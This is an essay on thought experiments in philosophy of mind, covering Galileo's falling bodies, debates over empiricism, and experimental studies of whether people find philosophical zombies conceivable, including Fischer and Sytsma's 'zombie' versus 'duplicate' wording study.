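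The historical record also suggests that Galileo didn't get his law of falling bodies from the thought experiment alone. El Skaf (2018) writes in *The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment* that Galileo used the same thought experiment in a manuscript from about 1590 and in his book of 1638, while developing two incompatible theories. In the first theory, speed depends on how dense a body is compared with the air or water around it, so lead falls faster than wood. Both times, Galileo limited the thought experiment to bodies made of the same material, a detail that most philosophers leave out. El Skaf concludes that its only purpose was to rule out weight as a cause of differences in speed.

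Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2007), in *On poor and not so poor thought experiments*, similarly think the thought experiment is one of the best ever devised for refuting a theory, but seriously flawed for establishing one. They add that a real experiment could also have refuted Aristotle. By 1605 the engineer Simon Stevin had dropped two lead balls, one ten times as heavy as the other, 30 feet onto a plank. Under Aristotle's theory, the lighter ball should have taken ten times as long to land, but Stevin heard what sounded like a single thud.

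### Where the knowledge comes from

Norton, in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, argues that thought experiments are ordinary arguments in picturesque form. He holds that pure thought can only transform what we already know, except perhaps for truths of logic, so any knowledge of nature we get from a thought experiment must already be in its premises. We often supply this knowledge without noticing. For example, we assume that a slow stone tied to a fast one will drag on it because we have spent our lives among things that pull on each other.

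Norton tests theories of thought experiments by how they deal with pairs of thought experiments that give opposite results. In one pair, a helicopter rotor pushes down a mass *m* of air every second at speed *v*, which produces a lift of *mv*. If you double the rotor's radius, it sweeps four times the area. If you also halve its rate of turning, the air moves at *v*/2 and the rotor pushes down 2*m* of it per second, so the lift is 2*m* × *v*/2, which is still *mv*. If you repeat these changes forever, you end up with an infinitely large rotor that doesn't turn but still produces a lift of *mv*. The other thought experiment starts with a rotor at rest, which produces no lift, and keeps doubling its size, so it ends with an infinitely large rotor that doesn't turn and produces no lift.

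If thought experiments are arguments, at least one of these two must contain a false premise or a bad step. The error is probably in the step from what holds at every finite size to what holds at infinite size, since both arguments use it and they can't both be right. The zombie and anti-zombie arguments also conflict, and both assume that whatever is ideally conceivable is possible. A defender of that principle can instead reject one of the claims about what is conceivable.

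Chalmers already states the zombie thought experiment as an argument, so Norton hardly needs to reconstruct it as one. The argument's only observational premise is that people are conscious. An empiricist like Norton can therefore accept the step from conceivability to possibility only if it is something like a truth of logic.

The philosopher James Robert Brown (not the Richard Brown who introduced shombies) disagrees with Norton in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*. He believes that laws of nature are relations between abstract entities, and that in a few thought experiments we perceive a law directly, with the mind's eye. His main example is Galileo's, which used no new observation. He argues that its result isn't a truth of logic either, because bodies might have fallen at speeds that depended on their colour. This would not have led to a contradiction, since tying two red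 stones together doesn't make anything redder.

Brown supports the idea of a mind's eye with a picture that proves a theorem. The picture shows a staircase whose columns are 1, 2, 3 and 4 squares high. A diagonal line splits it into half of a 4 × 4 square, which is 8 squares, and four half-squares, which make 2 more, so 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. The same picture works for any number of columns *n* and gives *n*²/2 + *n*/2. The textbook proof is quite different, and when Brown asks audiences of mathematicians whether they can see that proof in the picture, about half say they can't.

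The picture may well show that we can see a truth without arguing for it, but that truth is one of arithmetic. Brown needs Galileo's thought experiment to show that we can know nature directly, and Brown's own remark about colour counts against this. If speeds could have depended on colour and the thought experiment doesn't rule this out, anyone who concludes that *all* bodies fall alike must already believe that colour makes no difference, and we believe that because we have watched things fall.

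Norton also objects that we know when to distrust our eyes, for example in dim light, but have no such guide to the mind's eye. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) replies that people who are drunk or inattentive probably won't intuit anything of value. This doesn't help much with the errors that matter, which sober, attentive people can also make. The Roman poet Lucretius, for example, argued that space is infinite because you could always throw a spear at its supposed edge. He went wrong because he didn't know that space could be finite without having an edge, like the surface of a globe.

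### What the philosophical cases lack

Anyone can test Galileo's thought experiment by dropping two stones, but nobody can test the one about zombies. The encyclopedia points out that many scientific thought experiments are impossible to test as well. Isaac Newton imagined a universe containing only two spheres joined by a cord. He argued that if the cord is under tension, the spheres must be rotating, and with nothing else there, they must be rotating relative to space itself. Ernst Mach denied that the cord would be under tension in such a universe. Nobody can empty the universe to find out. When physicists can't test a thought experiment, they can end up in the same kind of deadlock as philosophers.

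In a 2003 paper, Peijnenburg and Atkinson proposed two signs of a poor thought experiment: it provokes conflicting intuitions, or its conclusion begs the question. Galileo's thought experiment has neither fault, but they think Mary and the zombies provoke conflicting intuitions. Cohnitz replies in *When are Discussions of Thought Experiments Poor Ones?* (2004) that they have misdescribed the debate. He thinks philosophers share the intuitions that Mary learns something and that zombies are conceivable, and disagree only about what follows. Peijnenburg and Atkinson answer that people who draw opposite conclusions from an intuition really disagree about the intuition itself.

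That answer is weak, since two people can agree that it is raining and still disagree about whether the match will go ahead. Cohnitz is right about type-B physicalists, but he overlooks type-A physicalists, who don't share the intuition that zombies are conceivable.

A second difference, which Damper observes in *Thought Experiments can be Harmful*, is that the theory behind thought experiments is far less developed in artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mind than in physics. This matters when an imagined case departs from the actual laws. The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes wanted to ban such cases, and the encyclopedia objects that we can learn a lot by asking what would have happened if gravity had weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. But we can learn from that case only because physicists can use equations to work out the consequences (planets, for instance,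 would have no stable orbits). We have no equations for working out what would follow from removing experience.

Cooper, in *Thought Experiments*, thinks we should treat scientific and philosophical thought experiments together. On her account, you start with a "what if" question and adjust your picture of the world until you reach either a consistent model or a contradiction. You have to make all the necessary adjustments. Galileo needed only a few to reach his contradiction, but a defender of zombies claims to have a consistent model, and so has to be sure that no necessary adjustment is missing.

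The philosopher Paul Thagard opposes any use of thought experiments as evidence. In *Thought Experiments Considered Harmful* (2014), he accepts that they can suggest hypotheses and expose flaws in theories, but says evidence should be reliable, repeatable, robust, shared between people and causally correlated with the world. He considers intuitions poorly suited to meeting this standard. In *Mind, Consciousness, and Free Will* (2018), he adds that even Putnam's XYZ, an imagined substance that seems just like water but has a different chemical makeup, is scientifically incoherent, because slight chemical changes to water have dramatic effects. He says there would be no life if ordinary water were replaced by heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms each have an extra neutron.

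The chemistry is a good reason to think that XYZ could not exist under our laws of nature, but Putnam only asked what the word "water" would refer to if it did. Thagard's standard of evidence also seems too strict as a general rule. We know by reasoning that there is no largest prime number, although prime numbers don't cause anything. His standard is more plausible for claims about how the actual world behaves, such as "all bodies fall alike". The zombie argument is a difficult case for him because its premises resemble the claim about primes, while its conclusion resembles the claim about falling bodies.

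### A magnet in a dark room

The Churchlands published their parody of the Chinese room in 1990, and it works as a warning about such arguments in general. They imagined a critic of James Clerk Maxwell, who had proposed in the 1860s that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic argues:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance, or brightness.
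3. Forces by themselves are not sufficient for luminance.
4. So electricity and magnetism are not sufficient for light.

The critic supports the third premise with a man who waves a magnet in a dark room. If Maxwell is right, the man is producing electromagnetic waves, so the room should light up, but it obviously stays pitch dark.

Maxwell's theory implies that the man is producing waves. But he can wave a magnet by hand only about three times a second, while visible light oscillates about 500 trillion times a second, so his waves oscillate far too slowly (and are far too weak) for anyone to see. Someone who knew only that light was supposed to be "forces" could still find it obvious that forces have nothing to do with brightness.

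Chalmers can reply that "luminance" is ambiguous. It can mean what light does, such as bouncing off mirrors and setting off reactions in the eye, or how brightness looks to someone who sees it. Maxwell's theory helped explain the first, so the critic was wrong about that, but it didn't explain the second, which is the problem of consciousness again. This is a fair reply, but the two meanings are much easier to separate now than they were before anyone had a good theory of light.

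### The vitalist's mistake

People were once just as confident that life could not be mechanical. In 1891 the biologist Hans Driesch took sea urchin embryos at the two-cell stage and shook them until the cells separated. He expected each cell to grow into half an animal, but each grew into a complete, smaller larva. Driesch came to believe that no machine could do this, because half a machine doesn't rebuild itself into a whole one, and he concluded that something nonphysical must guide the growth of living things. We now know that each cell carries a full set of genes and responds to signals from its neighbours, and hardly any biologist believes in Driesch's guiding factor.

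Chalmers thinks the comparison with consciousness fails. Driesch doubted that a physical mechanism could *do* what embryos do. To answer him, biologists had to explain growth, repair and reproduction, and once they had, nothing remained to explain. With consciousness, Chalmers says, we can explain everything the brain does and still ask why any of it feels like something.

Dennett answers with an imaginary vitalist who calls growth, repair and reproduction the easy problems and says the hard problem is life itself. We would think this person had failed to see that being alive consists of doing those things, and Dennett thinks Chalmers makes the same mistake about consciousness.

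Chalmers has a good answer, which is that the vitalist can't point to anything left over. If you try to imagine a dog that eats, grows, heals and has puppies but isn't alive, it is hard to say what it lacks. With consciousness, people think they can say what would be missing, such as the pain of a stubbed toe. A type-A physicalist will reply that this only shows how different the two cases seem. So the history of vitalism shows that people can be very sure that no mechanism will ever explain something and be mistaken, but it doesn't show that Chalmers is wrong.

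### When physics explains boiling

Defenders of the zombie argument can also point out that successful scientific explanations include a step of armchair reasoning. Physicists explain why a kettle boils by describing molecules that move faster until the vapour pressure matches the air pressure. Pockets of vapour then form inside the liquid, rise and burst. This explains boiling only if we can tell that the process described is boiling. We can tell that without another experiment, because someone who accepted the whole explanation and still asked whether the water was boiling would not have understood the word.

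Chalmers and Jackson developed this point in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (2001), when Jackson was already a physicalist. They start with P, the complete physical description, and add three things: the truths about what everyone experiences, the "that's all" clause T, and information about which place and time are yours. They claim that an ideal reasoner could deduce all ordinary truths from this. In the case of water, the reasoning might go:

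1. H2O is the stuff that fills the lakes around here, falls as rain, looks clear and quenches thirst.
2. If some stuff does all that around here, it is water.
3. So water is H2O.

The first line follows from the description. Chalmers and Jackson say we can know the second a priori because we understand the word "water". If they are right, the only gap in the explanation of water concerns experience, such as how water looks and tastes.

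They were replying to *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap* (1999), in which Ned Block and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker deny that scientific explanations need an a priori step of this kind. One of their objections is that nobody can define "water" or "boiling" using only terms from physics. Chalmers and Jackson reply that we don't need definitions to recognise cases. Suppose you look at a stopped clock that shows three o'clock, and it happens to be three o'clock. Most people agree that you don't *know* the time, although philosophers have never agreed on a definition of knowledge.

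Block and Stalnaker also say that physics leaves open whether the lakes contain a second, ghostly kind of water alongside the H2O. Chalmers and Jackson answer that T rules this out. They add that if some further fact could change your mind about whether the stuff in the lakes was water, we can include that fact in the description before you judge.

The objection that matters most for consciousness is about how we come to accept identities. Block and Stalnaker imagine one historian who studies Mark Twain and another who studies Samuel Clemens. They compare notes and find that Twain and Clemens were always in the same place at the same time. It is simpler to conclude that there was only one man than to look for a law of nature that kept two men together. Block and Stalnaker argue that scientists accept that water is H2O for the same sort of reason, and could likewise come to accept that pain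 is a brain state without deducing anything about pain from physics.

Chalmers and Jackson agree that simplicity guides us when we have only part of the evidence. But someone with a complete record of Clemens's life could see, without appealing to simplicity, that he was the man who signed himself "Mark Twain". Chalmers thinks that for pain, a complete physical record would still leave the question open.

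Chalmers and Jackson seem to be right about water, since it is hard to think of anything about it that their full description would leave open. Block and Stalnaker are right about how science works in practice, because chemists accepted that water is H2O without anything like a complete microphysical description of the world. So a physicalist can have good reasons to identify pain with a brain state and still need to explain why this identity is harder to deduce than others, such as that of water and H2O.

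The zombie argument also requires us to see that no physical description would ever fit consciousness, including descriptions that nobody has written. That is harder than recognising boiling in a description of molecules that someone shows us. Driesch could probably have recognised a good explanation of his embryos if someone had shown him one, but he was wrong to think that there couldn't be one.

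### Do conceivability arguments reveal only concepts?

An empiricist could accept the armchair step but hold that it tells us only about our concepts. We can find out whether every house is a building by trying to conceive of a house that isn't one, but this doesn't tell us whether any houses exist. In 1955, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed that we can find out what people mean by a word by describing cases and asking them whether the word applies. On this view, conceivability arguments do the same thing, with ourselves as the subjects. The zombie argument would then show only that many people have a concept of consciousness that no physical description satisfies. People who found zombies inconceivable would have a different concept.

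This explains why an empiricist needn't regard the method as magic, but it makes the result seem less consequential than it is. We can learn about the world by combining knowledge of concepts with an observation. If you know that no bachelor is married and you find out that Tom is a bachelor, you can conclude that Tom isn't married. Similarly, if nothing physical could count as consciousness and someone is conscious, then something nonphysical exists.

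You could avoid that conclusion by denying that anything fits the concept. A run of bad luck counts as a curse only if magic caused it, and most of us conclude that there are no curses. Few people will say that there is no pain. Type-B physicalists instead deny that our concept of pain tells us what pain is.

People can also disagree about zombies without disagreeing about concepts. Two people can understand the party rules the same way and still disagree about whether the rules are consistent, because one has missed a contradiction.

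## Whether intuitions about zombies are evidence

The zombie argument starts from the judgement that zombies make sense. Nobody has a formula for checking this judgement, so researchers have looked at how many people share it and why. If the judgement depends on something irrelevant, such as the word "zombie", we have reason to trust it less.

### What philosophers say

In autumn 2020 about 1,800 philosophers, just under a quarter of those invited, completed a survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* gives the three answers they could choose from on zombies. Leaving out people who skipped the question or didn't know the topic well enough, they answered:

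| Zombies are | Share of philosophers |
|---|---|
| Inconceivable | 16.4% |
| Conceivable but not metaphysically possible | 36.5% |
| Metaphysically possible | 24.4% |
| Some other answer | 22.5% |

About 61% of the philosophers surveyed in 2020 called zombies conceivable, though most of those thought them impossible. Opinions had barely changed since 2009. Among philosophers who took both surveys, the share who called zombies inconceivable fell from 19% to 16%, and the share who called them possible rose from 20% to 22%. Philosophers agree more about the Chinese room: 67% said that it doesn't understand Chinese, and 18% said that it does.

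The first premise of the zombie argument is that zombies are ideally conceivable, and it is hard to tell from these figures how many philosophers accept it. The survey didn't define "conceivable", so someone who had merely noticed no contradiction could have given the same answer as someone who accepts the premise. The 61% also didn't form their views independently. Most of them probably met zombies in the same few books and courses, where someone had already told them that zombies are conceivable.

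### A zombie and a duplicate

People who have never studied philosophy don't have this problem, but asking them about conceivability is difficult. In *Zombie Intuitions*, Fischer and Sytsma (2021) first described an unconscious physical duplicate of a person to laypeople and asked them directly whether it was conceivable and whether it was contradictory. People who find something contradictory should tend to find it inconceivable, but the two sets of answers were unrelated. About a quarter of participants gave conflicting answers, such as calling the duplicate both contradictory and conceivable.

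For their main experiment, they adapted Chalmers's test for positive conceivability, which is to imagine a situation, suppose it is actual, and ask whether a statement is true in it. Participants read a story in which scientists scan a person and build an exact physical copy, molecule by molecule. The copy has the same kind of body and brain as the original and behaves the same way, but "all is dark inside". Half the participants read a version that called the copy a "zombie", and the other half read an otherwise identical version that called it a "duplicate".

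Fischer and Sytsma recruited 638 native English speakers with little or no training in philosophy, through Google advertisements for a free personality test. They dropped everyone who failed an attention check or misreported how the story described the copy's brain or behaviour. That left 247 people, who rated statements about the copy on a scale from 1 (totally disagree) to 7 (totally agree). Some statements described it as having typical zombie features, such as a rotting body and a taste for humans, and four described it as conscious.

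To count as conceiving of a zombie, a participant had to accept that the copy's brain and behaviour were just like the original's and also deny that it was conscious. Of the 247, 188 clearly accepted the sameness. These are the shares of the 188 who denied each statement about consciousness:

| Statement about the copy | "Zombie" (93 people) | "Duplicate" (95 people) |
|---|---|---|
| It could have conscious experiences | 32% | 20% |
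| It would have an inner mental life, with feelings and emotions | 40% | 20% |
| It would be sentient and experience its surroundings | 31% | 16% |
| There is something it would feel like to be it | 31% | 22% |

For the second and third statements, the word "zombie" roughly doubled the number of people who denied consciousness. The difference for conscious experiences is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, and the difference in the last row isn't significant even on that test.

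### Rotting flesh and missing minds

Fischer and Sytsma attribute the difference to how people understand words with several related meanings. When you read "tomato", you think of red within about a quarter of a second. Usually this helps, and a writer who means a green tomato will say so. If a stereotype doesn't fit the context, readers can normally suppress it within a second.

They argue that readers can't fully suppress it when three conditions hold:

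1. One meaning of the word is far more familiar than the others.
2. To understand the rarer meaning, readers have to suppress some features of the familiar one.
3. They also have to keep some of its other features.

The features of a stereotype activate one another, so keeping some of them in mind makes it harder to suppress the rest. Fischer and Sytsma call the resulting error "linguistic salience bias".

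The word "zombie" meets all three conditions. Over 80% of its uses in a sample of American English concerned the monsters in films. In a computer model of word meanings described in *ZOMBIE INTUITIONS SM*, the study's supplement, its closest neighbours included "undead", "vampire" and "ghoul". Readers of philosophy have to drop the rotting flesh and keep the lack of experience. (The film stereotype isn't entirely coherent either, since people consider it typical of zombies both to lack conscious experience and to feel hungry.)

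People usually infer that anything with a body and behaviour just like ours is conscious. The word "zombie" biases them against this inference, so they give the physical sameness less weight. This would help explain Dennett's charge that philosophers who think they have imagined a zombie have imagined something that violates their own definition.

According to *Response to Sytsma and Roberts Allen Schmidtke* (2019), earlier experiments on automatic inferences were meant to expose fallacies in philosophers' arguments from illusion, and Sytsma had proposed a different explanation of the results. He later tested the bias account with Fischer and another colleague, and then applied it to zombies.

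Fischer and Sytsma conclude that the bias accounts for up to half of the apparent conceivability of zombies in thought experiments that use the word "zombie". They also conclude that only 15% to 20% of laypeople find zombies conceivable when the wording is neutral. This range excludes responses to the last statement, which they think many participants misunderstood.

Fischer and Sytsma don't think a majority is automatically right, since a few bright people may see what others miss. But the minority who denied that zombies are conscious had no more education or scientific training than the rest, and were slightly more religious, so Fischer and Sytsma treat the two groups as equals who disagree. On one well-known view, you should give an equal's opinion as much weight as your own, so a small minority should become much less confident. Fischer and Sytsma conclude that the zombie argument "does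 not get off the ground".

### Whether they asked the right question

The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Fischer & Sytsma's "Zombie Intuitions"* published commentaries by Chalmers, Frankish, Michelle Liu and Edouard Machery. Chalmers, in *Comments on Fischer and Sytsma (2021)*, says the result is unsurprising. Philosophers use "zombie" to mean a duplicate that isn't conscious, so the two groups were in effect answering different questions:

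1. Would a zombie duplicate of you be conscious?
2. Would a duplicate of you be conscious?

Chalmers would answer no to the first question, by definition, and yes to the second, because he thinks the actual laws of nature would make any duplicate of him conscious. Yet he believes zombies are conceivable. He says neither question is about whether an *unconscious* duplicate is conceivable, which is what the zombie argument depends on. He adds that the argument seemed no weaker when philosophers used other labels, such as Campbell's "imitation man".

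Both groups also read that all was dark inside the copy, so they were asked to imagine an unconscious duplicate, but this doesn't help much. Participants who understood the phrase and said the copy wasn't conscious may only have been repeating the story. Those who missed the phrase were answering Chalmers's second question. Others might have understood it and still insisted that such a copy would have to be conscious. Their answers would be real evidence against conceivability, but these participants can't be identified from the ratings.

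Chalmers is also right that denying consciousness to a "zombie" is hard to classify as a mistake, since a reader who thinks the copy feels nothing has understood the story. Thinking that the copy's flesh is rotting would be a misunderstanding, and participants did lean slightly that way when they read "zombie". Fischer and Sytsma need to show that the word makes people overlook that the copy is physically identical, but the 188 people in the table had all just confirmed that it is.

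Liu, in *All is Dark Inside*, accepts the finding about the word "zombie" but says it doesn't threaten the argument, which philosophers can state without the word. She objects to the claim that most laypeople can't conceive of zombies. To understand a metaphor, you need to know what it is about. Chalmers wrote that all is dark inside a zombie just after saying that it has no conscious experience. The story didn't mention experience, and "dark" can also mean sinister, gloomy or mysterious. In one of the preliminary studies, some people apparently took the phrase to mean that the creature was full of bad thoughts. Others may have ignored it. Liu suggests saying instead that something is strange about the duplicate's mind, as if "the lights are on but nobody is home".

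Fischer and Sytsma had anticipated part of this. If the story had said that the copy lacked conscious experience, participants could have answered by matching its words to those in the questions, without thinking about the physical sameness. They also doubt that a clearer statement would have led more participants to imagine a zombie. People who infer consciousness from a normal body and normal behaviour can also reason backwards, and may conclude that an unconscious copy must differ physically. This prediction is plausible, but they didn't test it. The title of their reply to the commentaries, *The challenge and art of examining conceivability intuitions*, is fair, because every way of wording the story seems to cause some problem.

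Readers can easily put consciousness back into a story that is meant to exclude it. In *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, Joshua Shepherd (2014) described Jim, who has no conscious awareness of anything to his right but still reacts to it. Larry creeps up on that side and Jim punches him on the nose. Of the 99 people who read this version, 40 said that Jim was aware he was punching Larry. They need not have been careless, since Jim might have felt his arm move. But if it is this hard to describe one punch without readers adding awareness, a single metaphor is unlikely to get them to imagine an entire life without it.

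### From 8% to 73%

Other studies have produced very different figures. In 2014, Anthony Peressini asked undergraduates whether a medical procedure could remove their inner experience while leaving their brain and behaviour unchanged. Fischer and Sytsma, who obtained the figures from him, report that 8% said this was possible, and that 12% said the same of a person physically and behaviourally identical to them but with no inner experience. At the other extreme, in Shepherd's study of humanoids that behave just like people, about 73% found an unconscious humanoid conceivable.

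| Study | Who answered | What they judged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shepherd | Laypeople | An unconscious humanoid that behaves like a person is conceivable | About 73% |
| PhilPapers | Philosophers | Zombies are conceivable | About 61% |
| Fischer and Sytsma, "zombie" | Laypeople | The copy would not be conscious | 31% to 40% |
| PhilPapers | Philosophers | Zombies are metaphysically possible | 24% |
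| Fischer and Sytsma, "duplicate" | Laypeople | The copy would not be conscious | 16% to 22% |
| Peressini | Undergraduates | An identical person without inner experience is possible | 12% |

The high figure for the humanoid in the first row suggests that people can make sense of a being without consciousness when nothing in its description strongly indicates that it is conscious. The figure isn't evidence that people find physical duplicates without experience conceivable, because the humanoid need not have a human brain.

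Peressini asked what was possible, so his figure should be compared with the 24% of philosophers who call zombies possible, not the 61% who call them conceivable. This comparison makes the gap between laypeople and philosophers much smaller. Liu also doubts that laypeople separate the different kinds of possibility. A student who hears about a medical procedure will probably think about what doctors could do, and Chalmers himself would expect such a procedure to fail.

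Fischer and Sytsma cite two more sets of results to show that common sense isn't dualist. When Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo asked people whether they agreed that science could one day fully explain having headaches, only 7% disagreed. Rodrigo Diaz tested more specific claims, such as that the feeling of pain is just neural activity in a certain brain region, and 20% to 25% disagreed. Diaz's results are more relevant, because someone can expect a complete science of headaches and still be a dualist. That science might include laws that connect brain states with nonphysical experiences.

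No researcher has yet both asked people in plain words whether an unconscious physical duplicate makes sense and shown that they understood the question. Until one does, the percentages mostly measure how people respond to particular sentences.

### Why Mary's first colour seems to matter

In *The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology*, the psychologist Iris Berent (2023) argues that two habits of thought give rise to the intuition that Mary gains something when she first sees colour. One is essentialism, the belief that a living thing has an inner nature that makes it what it is. Children, for instance, come to think that a raccoon painted to look like a skunk is still a raccoon. The other is intuitive dualism, the tendency to think of minds as separate from bodies. This tendency is stronger for knowledge than for seeing. People expect a person's knowledge to be more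 likely than other traits to survive death, and less likely to appear in a replica of the person's body.

On Berent's account, the two habits combine as follows:

1. An experience seems to transform someone if it affects their essence.
2. People locate a person's essence in the body.
3. Seeing colour seems bodily, because it involves the eyes, whereas knowing about colour vision seems detached from the body.
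4. So seeing colour seems to transform Mary, and her years of study don't.

In five experiments, laypeople judged whether various experiences were transformative and whether they would show up in the brain. They considered an experience transformative only when it seemed anchored in the body, and they expected a transformative experience to change the body. The effect was stronger among people with stronger dualist intuitions. Berent thinks we should find the opposite if Mary's experience impresses people because it seems nonphysical. In another paper in 2024, she argued that such intuitions can't be trusted to show what consciousness is, because they are linked to psychological biases.

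The results conflict with the Mary argument less directly than that suggests. Berent says she had to add assumptions to Chalmers's view to get a prediction about what readers think. A dualist who believes that laws tie experience to the brain will expect Mary's brain to change when she sees red. Whether an experience is transformative is also a separate question from whether it teaches you a new fact. Losing a leg changes someone's life even if they already knew every fact about it, while your first taste of an obscure fruit may teach you something without changing you much.

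Even a complete explanation of where an intuition comes from would not show whether it is true. Frankish applies this point to intuitions on both sides. Suppose experimenters made it clear that they meant a duplicate with our physical properties and no others, and most people said it would not be conscious. That would show that people think of consciousness as something nonphysical that the brain produces. If most people said it would be conscious, that would show that they think of consciousness as physical. Neither result would tell us what consciousness is unless we also knew that people's conception of it was accurate, and Frankish points out that scientists have often had to overturn or revise popular conceptions of nature.

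He suspects that people also pick up a theory from the word "zombie". Film zombies walk, moan and eat but are dead, as if life were a substance they had lost. Someone who accepts this idea while watching a film is ready to imagine a brain that does everything ours does but lacks a similar essence of consciousness.

### Cases that pull things apart

*Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions* sums up the original idea behind these experiments: if philosophers rely on intuitions about cases, someone should check what intuitions people have, what influences them and whether they are reliable. Machery, one of the best-known critics of thought experiments, treats verdicts about cases as ordinary judgements rather than intuitions in his 2017 book *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*. He sees them as made in circumstances where ordinary judgement is unreliable.

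Machery argues that philosophers' cases tend to be unusual, and that many of them separate features that normally go together. We learn to apply words such as "know" and "pain" to everyday cases, where the features occur together and it doesn't matter which of them we respond to. When a philosopher's case separates them, people have to pick one, and their choice can depend on the wording, the order of the questions or the culture they grew up in. Machery concludes that we should usually suspend judgement about such cases. He also thinks philosophers should give up questions that they could answer only by knowing what is possible in remote circumstances.

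The zombie is an extreme example. People normally judge that someone is in pain from groans, grimaces and injuries, and perhaps from what they know about nerves. Nobody has ever had to judge whether a person was in pain while knowing that all these things were present but irrelevant.

However, Machery's argument works best against judgements about what is true *in* a case. Zombies are described as lacking consciousness, so the dispute is over whether that description is coherent. People can judge coherence correctly even in cases they have never met. For example, anyone who knows the rules of chess can work out that White could have nine queens, by promoting all eight pawns, but never ten. They can do this because they know all the relevant rules, whereas philosophers have no such list for consciousness. A version of the objection therefore still applies, because philosophers are judging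 whether an unusual case is coherent without knowing what would make it incoherent.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson, who defended thought experiments for years, argues in *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024) that many of our judgements come from heuristics, quick methods that usually work but sometimes fail. One heuristic is to assume that a tiny change makes no difference to what we call something. If you take one grain from a heap of sand, you still have a heap, but if you keep applying this rule, you end up calling a single grain a heap. Williamson uses the term "overfitting" for what happens when philosophers trust every such judgement and build complicated theories to accommodate them all, like a scientist who bends a curve to pass through faulty measurements.

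If a heuristic makes zombies seem coherent, dualism might be a case of overfitting. One plausible candidate is the heuristic of treating two things as distinct when thinking about one doesn't bring the other to mind. This works for cups and saucers but fails for Hesperus and Phosphorus, which are both Venus. But a plausible story isn't enough to discredit the intuition. Type-A physicalists may also rely on a heuristic, such as treating anything that acts like a person as a person, which could explain why some people find zombies absurd.

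### Arguments in place of intuitions

Cappelen replies in *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions* that philosophers don't characteristically rely on intuitions as evidence, so experimental philosophy of this kind rests on a false assumption. Max Deutsch argues similarly in *The Myth of the Intuitive* (2015) that philosophers give reasons for their verdicts. For example, if you look at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, we can say that you don't know the time because your belief is true only by luck. If that reason is good, it doesn't matter how many people have the intuition.

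This is partly true of zombies. Chalmers reports that they seem conceivable, but he also argues that they are, from the claim that physics describes only structure and dynamics. A survey can't refute that argument, and answering it would weaken his position more than Fischer and Sytsma could by showing that a word influences people.

But the argument also needs the premise that our concept of experience isn't a concept of structure or dynamics. Here Chalmers relies on the judgement that someone could explain everything a brain does and leave the experience unexplained. This is a judgement about a described case, much like the one about zombies. Every argument has some unargued premise, but his is a problem because his opponents deny it. The Mary argument begins with a judgement of this kind, that Mary learns something.

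### Ordinary judgement

Williamson argues in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) that thought experiments use no special faculty. When you consider the stopped clock, you judge that if someone were in that situation, they would have a justified true belief without knowledge. This takes the same ability as judging that if the sofa had been shorter, it would have fitted up the stairs. That ability is fallible, but we couldn't manage without it, and anyone who rejects it in philosophy has to explain why they trust it in everyday life.

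This is a good defence of the stopped clock but a much weaker defence of zombies, because on Williamson's account we find out whether something is possible by supposing it and working out what would follow, while keeping fixed what things actually are. If the supposition leads to a contradiction, the thing is impossible. For example, given that gold is the element with 79 protons, supposing that there is gold with 78 leads to a contradiction, though nobody could have discovered the contradiction without chemistry.

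Suppose that there is a zombie. If pain is a brain state, and we hold that identity fixed when we imagine the zombie, then the zombie has pain, which contradicts the definition of a zombie. If pain is something beyond the brain state, there is no contradiction. So we can't use this method to show whether zombies are possible until we know what pain is. The only judgement people easily make here is that an exact copy of you would be conscious, and Chalmers agrees.

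### Rational intuition

George Bealer defended intuition more ambitiously. He thought a rational intuition is a distinct kind of mental state, in which something *seems* true when you consider it. It differs from a belief because it can persist after you stop believing the claim. Frege's assumption that every condition defines a set still seems true to many people who know Russell's proof that it is false. Bealer held that intuitions are evidence, though fallible, because part of fully possessing a concept is having mostly correct intuitions about it, at least under good enough conditions. He thought this was true of central philosophical concepts such as consciousness, but not of a concept like water, which depends on what the liquid in lakes is made of.

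If Bealer is right, surveys of laypeople may be irrelevant, because many of them may not fully possess the concept. Fischer and Sytsma have some evidence of this. Participants' answers to the first three statements about consciousness were closely related, but their answers to "there is something it would feel like to be" the copy were only weakly related to the others. Philosophers use that phrase to explain what they mean by consciousness. In *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, Sytsma and Machery had already argued that earlier experiments failed to show that ordinary people have the philosophers' concept.

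That protects the zombie intuition from the surveys, but it also means a dualist can't claim that the intuition is common sense. It also doesn't help resolve disagreements among philosophers. Dennett and Chalmers have each thought about consciousness for decades, yet Dennett finds zombies absurd and Chalmers finds them coherent. On Bealer's theory, at least one of them doesn't fully possess the concept or has been thinking in poor conditions. We can't use the theory to tell which one without first finding out whether zombies are conceivable.

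### Expertise

The simplest defence is that philosophers are better at judging such cases than other people, just as physicists are better than the public at judging theories in physics. Philosophers have practice in keeping to a strange definition, separating the impossible from the merely unlikely, and noticing what a description leaves open. These skills look valuable given that Fischer and Sytsma had to exclude about 60% of the participants in their experiments, many for getting the story wrong.

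Training doesn't make philosophers immune to irrelevant influences, though. The 2020 survey asked whether you should divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five, and whether you should push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley. Of those who took a side on the first question, 89% would divert the trolley when the questions came in one order, compared with 78% when the order was reversed. Fischer and Sytsma also report that the kind of bias they describe affects professional philosophers' judgements about other words, and infer that it affects what philosophers say about zombies.

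That inference is uncertain. Philosophers of mind have read "zombie" in its technical sense hundreds of times, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether they respond differently to "zombie" and "duplicate". The survey also found no significant order effect between the questions of whether consciousness poses a hard problem and whether physicalism is true. Philosophers' views about consciousness may be more settled than their views about trolleys. More evidence may arrive soon. The Experimental Philosophy Blog (2026) announced in July that Ivar Hannikainen and Joshua Knobe were running a study of philosophers' intuitions about thought experiments.

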